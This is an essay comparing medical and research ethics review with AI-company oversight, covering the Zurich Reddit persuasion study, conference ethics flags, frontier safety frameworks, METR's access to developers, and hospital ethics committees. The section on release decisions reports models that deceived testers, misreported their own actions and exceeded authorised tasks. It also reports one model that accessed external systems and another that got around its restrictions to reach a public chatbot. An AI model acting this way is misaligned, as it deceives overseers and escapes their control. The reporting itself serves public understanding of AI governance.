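A university committee that can only give advice is much weaker. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models without disclosing this, which broke the forum's rules. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some users, the researchers first used another model to guess their age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts so that the argument could be tailored to them.

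A faculty ethics committee had considered the project in 2024. According to the university, the committee called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. Swiss law requires an official ethics committee to approve research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, but this requirement does not cover an experiment in political persuasion. The forum's moderators said that the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

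The members found out from the moderators in April 2025. The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that a person had checked every comment before it was posted. The university formally warned the lead researcher, the team decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

The committee had noticed the main problems in advance but lacked the power to make its advice binding, so better ethical judgement would have made little difference. An American board could have insisted on all three points, though it could also have waived consent if it judged the risk to be minimal.

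### Ethics flags at conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement of broader impact in 2020. The next year it issued ethics guidelines, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. The conferences have since added checklists and a way for reviewers to flag a paper for ethics review.

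*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened after reviewers at ICLR used the flag. Flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, partly because the conference grew. The team found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
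|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 |
| Methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

In 83% of cases, the researchers did not change their methods or procedures. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. One author told Nishi and colleagues that review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

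The study may underestimate the effect of flags, because it could not count projects that researchers abandoned. It also left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, and authors have the most reason to meet a reviewer's demands when acceptance is still possible. Still, the review comes too late, because the team has usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time a reviewer sees the paper. Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics submission before the full paper, and they want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit. Both changes would help with academic research, but they would not affect a company that releases a model without submitting a paper about it.

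### From capability test to release decision

Frontier developers review their own models under frontier safety frameworks, which state laws now require the largest developers to publish. OpenAI's main one is called the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, staff test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or speed up AI research. If the results reach the "High" threshold, the model needs adequate safeguards before release, and if they reach "Critical", it also needs them during development.

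At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and the evidence about safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide whether to accept it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly left the final decision to its chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer", the executive in charge of the policy.

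In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The company can presumably drop those practices most easily, since the law does not require them.

A release decision depends only partly on a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite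 meet the bar" on these points.

So the reported reason was the model's behaviour, not a dangerous capability. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the new model was less prone to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company therefore kept selling a model in its highest risk category while holding back a successor it trusted less. This can be consistent if the older model's safeguards are good, but customers have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgement that they are.

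Two worrying incidents at OpenAI in 2026 happened before any release decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to be offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

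A medical board would have reviewed the equivalent experiment before it started. A review held only before release would have missed both incidents, however strict it was.

Anthropic has begun to act at these earlier stages. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted these steps.

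These decisions are evidence that commercial pressure does not always win, since both companies gave up or postponed something valuable. But the executives who stop a release can also restart it. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may have fixed the earlier version's faults, but it did not need anyone outside the company to agree that it had. The public also hears about the releases that a company stops but has no list of the others that a more cautious reviewer would have stopped.

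### What outside evaluators see

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, has had unusually close access to frontier developers. It takes no payment for this work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the companies give it computing credits and access to their models.

The terms of access have improved. Some earlier agreements required METR to submit its reports to the company for approval. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could not veto its publication, but they could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could withdraw without the public finding out. METR said that the pilot behind the report was not designed to provide robust accountability.

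METR has also publicly criticised one of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes on its own models. METR (2026) concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The report's argument drew on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

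From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview employees so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

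Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

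This is a serious argument, but a reader cannot tell which redactions protect the public and which protect the company. Medicine has a partial answer to this problem, since drug companies show the FDA trade secrets that they never publish. The public can tolerate this secrecy more easily because the FDA can refuse to approve the drug. METR also sees secrets, but it cannot block a release and can publish only part of what it learns.

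METR's access still made a difference. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The estimate mattered because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a comment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that it looked to her as if the company had crossed it.

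Five days after METR published its criticism, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The criticism may have hastened the announcement, though McCandlish had already said a report on the company's position was coming.

### Five questions about each form of review

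| | Is it mandatory? | Is it independent? | Does it act before harm? | Can it stop the activity? | Does anyone check that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | For applicants to participating grant programmes | Partly; the reviewers are colleagues at the same university | Yes, before the grant is paid | Only if the funder agrees | Surveys of researchers |
| Zurich's committee | Swiss law on human research did not require it | Partly; it belonged to the researchers' faculty | Yes | No | No known evaluation |
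| Conference review | For anyone who submits a paper | Mostly | After the research, before publication | It can stop publication at that conference | Nishi and colleagues did, for ICLR |
| A developer's release review | Some laws require a framework, but the company largely sets the standard | No | Before release, but often after internal use | Yes | Outside evaluators, in part |
| METR's assessments | No; the company must agree | Mostly, but it relies on companies for access | Sometimes | No | Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence |

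Only the developer can stop a model's release, and it is the least independent reviewer in the table. Most medical boards also judge their own institution's research, but the institution cannot overrule a board's refusal, whereas OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. A company could make its safety group's refusals final without any new law, though it could presumably reverse that rule as well.

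### Proposals for a binding board

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan 2019), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, offers the most detailed plan for a committee to review AI research. Jordan models it on the biosafety committees that review experiments with recombinant DNA and dangerous organisms, because they match the level of scrutiny to the hazard. Each institution would have a local committee of at least seven people, including experts in AI and someone from outside the institution. It would also give the government an assurance of compliance, as universities do for medical research. A public register would list the projects.

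The committee would sort projects into four risk groups. Projects in group 1 pose no threat to people's welfare or their ability to make decisions, such as Jordan's example of a game that adapts to the player. Autocorrect is in group 2 because it may weaken people's spelling. Group 3 covers systems that could interfere significantly with human welfare, and group 4 covers those that could do irreparable damage, such as a superintelligence that copies itself beyond human control. Local committees would approve work in group 2 and send the most serious cases to a federal committee.

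Requiring approval at the low end of the scale, for something like autocorrect, would overload the committees with harmless projects, which is a common complaint about medical boards. At the dangerous end, a biologist usually knows which virus they are working with, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training. The committee would have to assign the risk group before it had the main evidence, or review the model again at several points during training.

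Jordan's federal committee would have resembled the NIH committee on recombinant DNA, which once reviewed gene therapy trials in public. In April 2019, six months before Jordan's paper came out, NIH ended that role and turned the committee into a forum for discussing new technologies. One can read this as a success, since a review that is no longer needed should end, or as a warning that governments lose interest. Jordan anticipates other failures, including rigid procedures, capture by powerful interests and a lack of resources or enforcement powers. OHRP's recent history suggests the last is a real danger.

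A newer, narrower proposal in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research, aimed mainly at military use. Researchers could still investigate and publish what they liked. A committee could use the veto only for predefined reasons, such as credible evidence of military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. The proposal includes appeals and protection against retaliation. People from the affected communities would sit on the committee with the same power as the technical experts.

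Sahoo and colleagues argue that someone must have the authority to refuse, and they offer a simple model of how enforceable responsibility shrinks as more organisations share it. If *n* organisations each have a share of the responsibility, and each additional one cooperates with probability *α*, the enforceable fraction is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With their default values of six organisations and a probability of 0.95, this is about 13%. The model assumes that a veto raises the fraction to 100%, so it illustrates their view but cannot show that a veto works.

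Their stronger argument is that a university turning down military work loses the contract to a less scrupulous rival, so voluntary restraint tends to collapse. But this also counts against their suggestion that individual universities and funders could start adopting vetoes now, because the work could move to an institution without one. Leaving publication free creates another gap, because an army can use a published method or published weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves) without asking for a transfer.

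People also disagree about who should have such power. Sahoo and colleagues argue that people who live under surveillance or bombardment know things about these systems that experts don't, and that merely consulting them changes little. Others will object that an elected government should decide what its armed forces may use. That objection is weaker when the army belongs to a dictatorship, or when the people at risk live abroad and have no vote. A board that reviewed only the danger of accidents and misuse would avoid much of this dispute, but it would leave out the harm that worries Sahoo and colleagues most.

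Any binding board would need members who understand frontier models, and most people who do either work for the developers or want to work for them. If developers paid the board and could choose among several, it would have the same incentive as a commercial IRB to keep its clients happy. A public board could avoid that incentive, but it would need access at least as good as METR's and the legal power to delay training or internal use as well as release.

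Anthropic has just chosen to delay its next model for about as long as a university's review board takes, on average, to complete a full review. Developers may object that their field moves too fast for outside review, but a leading developer can evidently accept a wait of that length when it chooses the timing. The wait might put it at a greater disadvantage if a board imposed it and competitors did not have to wait.

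## Hospital ethics committees, clinical ethicists and their counterparts in AI companies

A review board decides whether research on people may begin. A hospital ethics committee deals with patients already in the hospital's care, and it can usually only advise. Most of the ethics boards and in-house ethicists that AI companies have tried could also only advise, so the hospital committee is a closer model for them than the review board is.

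### How the committees spread

One early committee did have the power to decide who received treatment. In 1962 a new dialysis centre in Seattle could treat only a few of the people dying of kidney failure. Doctors first ruled out patients who were medically unsuitable. A committee of seven, including a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader, then chose among the rest, considering factors such as income, family, occupation and future potential. After *Life* magazine described the committee that November, critics objected that it favoured people who resembled its members. In 1972 Congress voted to extend Medicare to nearly all patients with kidney failure, which eventually removed most of the need to choose.

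Pope (2011), in *Legal Briefing*, counts dialysis committees and the committees of doctors that approved abortions at some hospitals among the forerunners of the hospital ethics committee. Annas and Grodin (2016), in *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*, explain that the abortion committees ended when the Supreme Court held in 1973 that a state could require a doctor to have a licence but could not require a committee of other doctors to approve the procedure first.

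The modern committee owes more to the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a 22-year-old in New Jersey who was in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents wanted the hospital to remove her ventilator, but her doctors refused without an assurance that they would not be sued. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that the doctors could remove it without civil or criminal liability if a hospital ethics committee agreed with them that she had no reasonable possibility of recovering awareness. The court took the idea from a law review article by a Texas paediatrician, Karen Teel, according to Baylor Line's *Dying Isn't Simple Anymore*. Quinlan kept breathing without the ventilator and lived until 1985.

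The court called this body an ethics committee but gave it a medical question to answer. New Jersey later renamed such bodies "prognosis committees" and limited their membership to neurologists and neurosurgeons. No other state's courts copied the immunity, but some hospitals liked the idea of settling disputes without a judge. A committee of the American Hospital Association suggested that each ethics committee have three lawyers, one for the hospital, one for the committee and one to give neutral advice.

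Fear of lawsuits led to the first hospital ethics committees, and the Quinlan ruling came three years before both the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. As with research review, committees had begun to form before the principles were published.

The federal government encouraged hospitals to form ethics committees but did not require them. In 1982 a newborn with Down syndrome and a blocked oesophagus died in Bloomington, Indiana, after the parents declined surgery, much as the baby at Johns Hopkins had in 1969. The Reagan administration responded with rules against withholding treatment from disabled infants. The American Academy of Pediatrics proposed hospital committees as a substitute, and the courts eventually struck down the rules. In 1983 the President's Commission endorsed ethics committees and published a model law, which few states adopted. In 1984 the health department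 recommended that hospitals form "Infant Care Review Committees". Its model committee would meet within 24 hours of a dispute and appoint one member to argue for treating the child.

The Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits most American hospitals, had more success. Hospitals need accreditation partly to qualify for Medicare payments. In 1992 the Commission began requiring a "mechanism" for considering ethical issues, and most hospitals responded by setting up a committee. The requirement is still vague. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of how hospitals employ ethicists, quotes the 2023 version, under which hospitals must have a process for staff, patients and families to address ethical issues. It does not mention committees or consultants.

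About 1% of American hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983, and more than 90% did by 2001, according to *Hospital/clinical ethics committees' notion*. Those figures don't show how many hospitals had set one up before the Joint Commission acted in 1992, so its role in the increase may be smaller than the timing suggests.

### One consultation, from request to recommendation

Suppose a 79-year-old man has been on a ventilator for three weeks after a severe stroke, and his doctors don't expect him to regain consciousness. His daughter wants them to continue every treatment. His son remembers him saying he never wanted to live on machines. A nurse who finds the situation distressing calls the hospital's ethics service.

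Fox, Danis and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, found that every hospital with an active ethics consultation service let anyone involved in a case request a consultation. Only 2% required the permission of the doctor in charge. Roughly three-quarters did not require staff to tell the patient or family beforehand, which is harder to defend.

In most hospitals, a small team, typically about four people, handles the case. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities gives a fair idea of their work in the task list of its *HEC-C Program Application* (2021), the form for a certificate it backs. They collect the medical, social and legal facts, find out what each person values, and work out which parts of the dispute are ethical and which are legal or medical. They are also supposed to consider how their own experiences might be influencing them.

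The team uses the four principles to analyse what it has heard. It considers respect for autonomy by asking who may legally speak for the patient and what he would have chosen. The remark to his son is evidence, though a written directive would be stronger. The team considers beneficence by asking what the ventilator can still achieve for him, and non-maleficence by asking how much harm it does him through infections, sores and discomfort. Justice will probably matter least. Another patient may need the bed, but Evans observes that justice never weighs very heavily in bioethical discussions, and a consultant who raised the shortage of beds at this point would give the daughter good reason to distrust the process.

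The team then brings the family and the doctors together. It might recommend continuing the ventilator for another week, agreeing in advance on what would count as improvement, and withdrawing it if the patient doesn't improve. The recommendation goes into the medical record, but the doctors and the person with legal authority to speak for the patient still make the decision.

On average, the services that Fox and colleagues surveyed recommended a single best course in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable options in 50%, and made no recommendation in 4%. This is roughly what one would expect from principles that list the considerations without ranking them.

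However, the principles may do little to settle these disputes. Annas and Grodin, who have both served on such committees, believe that the vast majority of supposed ethical disputes are problems of communication. The daughter may never have heard a clear prognosis, or may not know what her father told her brother. If they are right, a skilled mediator who had never read Beauchamp and Childress could settle many of these cases, and the benefit would come from having someone whose job is to get people talking.

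### When a committee's word is final

In most of the country, a doctor does not have to consult the committee or follow its advice. But some doctors told Annas and Grodin that they found the advice extremely hard to disregard, because a patient who came to harm afterwards could use it against them in court. This legal risk may also discourage some doctors from consulting the committee.

Texas is the best-known exception. When a family wants life-sustaining treatment that the doctor considers inappropriate, the hospital can take the dispute to an ethics or medical committee. Under the procedure Pope described in 2011, the family got at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting. If the committee sided with the doctor, the hospital had to continue treatment for ten days while it looked for another provider willing to take the patient. On the eleventh day it could stop treatment. A hospital that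 had followed these steps was immune from lawsuits and prosecution.

Under the Texas procedure, a hospital's own committee judges disputes between the hospital's doctors and families. After years of criticism, the state changed the procedure in 2023. Families now get seven days' notice, according to the Texas Hospital Association. Hospitals must also report data to the state, and committees may not consider a patient's disabilities, according to an official analysis from the Texas Legislature. The physician Robert Fine writes in the Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'* that the whole process now takes about 35 days instead of 14. He worries that the extra weeks may prolong the lives of patients who are ready to die.

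Other states give committees narrower powers. In Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia and Tennessee, a committee can make decisions for a patient who has no relative or close friend available. In New York, a legally independent minor can decide about life-sustaining treatment only if a committee approves. These powers mostly apply when the patient cannot make the decision with the doctor, or when the two are deadlocked. As in Texas, people who stand to lose when a committee can impose an outcome tend to want notice, time and written reasons. People whose product could be blocked by an AI company's ethics board would probably want the same.

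### What the surveys and the trial measured

Ellen Fox, a physician and ethics consultant, led two national surveys of hospital ethics services. The first was conducted in 1999 and 2000 and published in 2007. Fox recalls in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (2016) that the survey found wide variation in practice, many consultants with little training, and hardly any checks on quality. Bioethicists called the results a "wake-up call" and responded with standards, a code of ethics and eventually a certificate. For the second survey, the researchers approached 600 hospitals between March 2017 and September 2018, and 77% responded.

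| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Median number of cases per service in a year | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated cases nationwide in a year | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Services with a formal process for evaluating their work | 28% | 19% |
| Hospitals whose respondent thought funding was sufficient | 83% | 57% |

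The rise in trained consultants is not statistically significant. The number of cases nearly doubled, but large hospitals accounted for almost all of the increase. Services at hospitals with 500 or more beds handled a median of 32 cases in a year, compared with one at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds. These small hospitals make up half of all American general hospitals, and only just over half of them had handled any cases.

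A low number of cases does not prove that a service is failing, since a small hospital sends many of its sickest patients elsewhere and its staff may settle disagreements informally. But American hospitals admit about 35 million patients a year, so even 68,000 consultations amount to roughly one for every 500 admissions. Serious disagreements about care are very likely more common than that. The survey also relied on the person most involved in ethics at each hospital, who had little reason to understate the service's activity.

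In 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomised trial that gives better evidence about what an ethics consultation does. At seven hospitals, they enrolled 551 intensive care patients whose treatment had led, or seemed about to lead, to a conflict over values. They offered a consultation in 278 cases and left the other 273 to usual care.

Roughly the same proportion of patients died in each group, so the consultants were not simply talking families into ending treatment. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group had spent an average of 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 in the other group, according to Nanavaty in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. They also spent about a day and a half less in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. The number of days on artificial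 nutrition and hydration did not differ significantly. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) notes that the consultations made no difference to outcomes for survivors. Of the doctors, nurses and patients or relatives interviewed, 87% agreed that the consultation had helped.

Schneiderman and colleagues counted treatment as "nonbeneficial" if the patient died in hospital, which nobody could have known for certain at the time. A family might still value three more days with a dying parent. Comparing only the patients who died can also mislead if the intervention being tested changes who dies, though the similar death rates make this less of a concern here. The trial tested consultants working on open conflicts at hospitals willing to take part, so its results may not apply to a committee that sees one case a year. Still, no one has produced a comparable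 trial for institutional review boards, which have far more power.

Annas and Grodin are much less impressed. They write that committees have had no measurable role in improving care at the end of life, and call it discouraging that dying in American hospitals was still widely regarded as a scandal after 40 years. Both findings can be true, because if most hospitals hold only a handful of consultations each year, a consultation can shorten futile treatment by a few days without changing national practice. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* (Crico, Sanchini and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review, also found it unclear whether committees succeed in helping staff with controversial cases.

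### Who gives the advice

Ethics advisers are typically doctors or nurses who also have another job. In the second survey, doctors and nurses made up nearly half of the people who performed consultations, and social workers, chaplains and administrators made up another 30%. Only 2% were described as ethicists and 3% as philosophers. About 40% had learned under an experienced colleague's supervision, and about the same share had taught themselves.

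Since 2018, advisers have been able to earn a national credential, Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C). Candidates need a bachelor's degree in any subject and 400 hours of relevant experience in the previous four years, or about two hours a week. They must also pass a multiple-choice exam, which has 110 questions according to a Baylor College of Medicine blog. Such an exam can test knowledge of the law on surrogates, but hardly the ability to calm a furious family. The blog reports that ethicists disagree about the programme, and it describes the requirements as lenient by medical standards.

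The number of HEC-C holders is growing slowly. *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023) reported 779 by June 2023, out of more than 27,000 consultants. Fox's *One Letter Apart* found that the public directory, which holders can choose not to join, listed 1,010 in August 2026. It also found one person in the directory for the HCEC-C, a similar-sounding credential that a private education company awards for completing its courses.

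Fox points out that no licensing board regulates ethics consultants as such, so hospitals must decide which credentials to accept. In this respect a clinical ethicist is closer to an AI ethicist than to a surgeon. A hospital can choose anyone to give ethical advice, and most of the people who do so have no certificate. Mittelstadt contrasts medicine, which has professional accountability, with AI, which lacks it, but this contrast holds only for the doctors and not for the people who advise them on ethics.

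### Outside boards at Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James, mainly over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

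The dispute over Google's council, like the one in Seattle, was about whose values the members would bring. Hospitals largely avoid such disputes because their ethics committees work within limits set by law and medical practice, and because few people outside the hospital know who the members are. Google's council had a broad brief, famous members and no settled rules to apply, so people had little else to judge it by than its membership.

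Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created its AI ethics board in 2018 and kept it for longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, even though Axon had already paused the project.

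The board helped keep face recognition off Axon's body cameras for years, and the publicity around the resignations made the drones harder to revive. But Axon could change its policy at any time, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on the company's cameras.

A doctor who ignores a hospital ethics committee may face a lawsuit in which the patient's record shows the committee's advice, whereas Axon faced a week of bad press for ignoring its AI ethics board. Members of an unpaid or lightly paid board can also resign only once, so they are likely to threaten to resign only over the worst cases and not to contest lesser ones.

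### Ethicists on the payroll

Companies have also hired their own ethicists, and several later dismissed them. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. In 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. After Elon Musk bought Twitter that same year, the company cut most of the group that studied bias in its algorithms.

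Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to products. Microsoft reduced it to seven people in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. Platformer also obtained a recording of an executive telling the team about the pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it was still investing in the work. The company therefore kept the people who wrote policy but not the team that helped product staff apply it, much like a hospital that keeps its ethics policies but closes its consultation service.

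Researchers who interviewed people in these jobs found difficulties beyond a few well-known dismissals. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many said their companies acted on ethics mainly after outside pressure, such as bad press, and rewarded employees for other things. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied the employees responsible for ethics at technology companies. They argued that these "ethics owners" have to work within Silicon Valley's beliefs, including its faith in markets and technical solutions, and so tend to turn ethical problems into ones a checklist or tool can solve.

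*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, reports that ethics workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches. They could not easily express their results in the metrics managers used, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem was therefore personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

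Hospital ethicists also have trouble measuring what they do, and in hospitals with more than 500 beds only 32% of respondents thought their ethics service had enough money. But they are usually asked whether to continue a treatment, and the hospital can often keep treating the patient while people discuss it. In a company, the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so an adviser who delays it becomes unpopular. People who are frustrated with their employers may also be keener to talk, which would bias interview studies.

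By 2026 the people with the most authority over risk at frontier developers were seldom called ethicists. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is a co-founder who trained as a physicist. OpenAI's Saachi Jain, who explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, runs safety systems. Both are closer to a hospital's chief medical officer than to its ethicist, because they help make the decisions.

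Philosophers have also taken on a role in AI companies that has no real equivalent in a hospital. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, is the main author of the constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026. The document sets out the values and judgement Anthropic wants the models to have, and the company uses it in training. Askell's wording can affect millions of conversations, whereas a hospital ethicist advises on one patient and may never learn whether the doctor followed the advice. But her work concerns how the model should behave, and it gives her no evident say over whether the company should build or sell the next one.

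### Designing a better adviser

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces in designing an ethics board to reduce risk. The company must decide on the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. The board could advise the company's directors, oversee model releases, interpret the company's principles or hear from whistleblowers. It could sit inside the company or in a separate legal entity, and its decisions could be binding or non-binding.

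These choices depend on one another. An internal board learns about problems sooner than an outside one, but the company can dissolve it more easily. An outside board may find out about a product when everyone else does, as Axon's board nearly did with the school drones. Binding decisions need a legal structure that the chief executive cannot simply override, and companies have little reason to create one voluntarily. Schuett and colleagues offer a set of options and do not claim that one design suits every company.

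In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) propose including an ethicist in the development team, ideally as a full member from the planning stage onwards. If that costs too much, they suggest that an ethicist from elsewhere regularly join the team's meetings. The ethicist would help identify problems such as biased training data, explain which ethical theory an argument relies on, and offer several defensible options. The proposal draws partly on clinical ethics advice in hospitals and concerns medical AI, though they think it could apply widely.

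McLennan and colleagues depart from hospital practice mainly on timing. A hospital consultation starts when somebody notices a problem and asks for help, which they think is too late for developers. Developers may not recognise an ethical issue, and they settle much of a product's final form while designing it. McLennan and colleagues therefore want regular meetings whether or not anyone has a complaint. Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years with biological engineers at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended laboratory meetings, helped to draft protocols and co-wrote papers.

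The proposal gives the ethicist no power to govern the project, because McLennan and colleagues believe open discussion depends on that, but they do want the team to settle at the outset how it makes decisions. An engineer will probably speak more freely to a colleague than to an inspector. The danger is that the ethicist comes to share the team's hopes for the product, or that the company cites the ethicist's presence as proof of its good conduct, a risk McLennan and colleagues acknowledge as "ethics washing". Lunshof's example is encouraging, but an academic laboratory can tolerate criticism more easily than a company competing to release a model.

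### What a hospital gives its adviser

Hospital and AI company ethics advisers share several weaknesses. They usually have no licence or veto, and the organisation they advise normally pays them. Hospital advisers still have some advantages, though not because their principles are better.

The Joint Commission's requirement is one of them. A hospital that closed its ethics service would still need some process to show the inspectors, whereas Microsoft did not have to satisfy any accreditor when it closed its team. AI companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained it. But the standard is voluntary, and a company can meet it without employing an ethicist. The hospital requirement, for its part, does not ensure that anyone uses an ethics service. In the second survey, 14% of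 hospitals with a service had handled no cases in the previous year.

The hospital adviser also gets a defined case. The man on the ventilator has a diagnosis and a family, and somebody must make a decision within days. An adviser at an AI company more often gets a question such as whether a chatbot should be warmer, which affects millions of people in different ways and has no natural deadline except the launch. The principles are harder to apply to such a question because a change that benefits one user may harm another. But companies also have cases as specific as a hospital's, such as a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user. A developer could send that conversation to an ethics adviser with the authority to ask what went wrong.

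Finally, a hospital adviser can usually meet the person affected, though not every adviser does. In the second survey, 70% of active services often or always spoke one-to-one with patients or relatives, and 63% often or always observed the patient, while 91% spoke with clinical staff. This suggests that even hospital advisers hear the staff's version of a dispute more easily than the patient's or family's. An adviser in an AI company may instead see usage statistics and a few complaints, and the people harmed may not be users.

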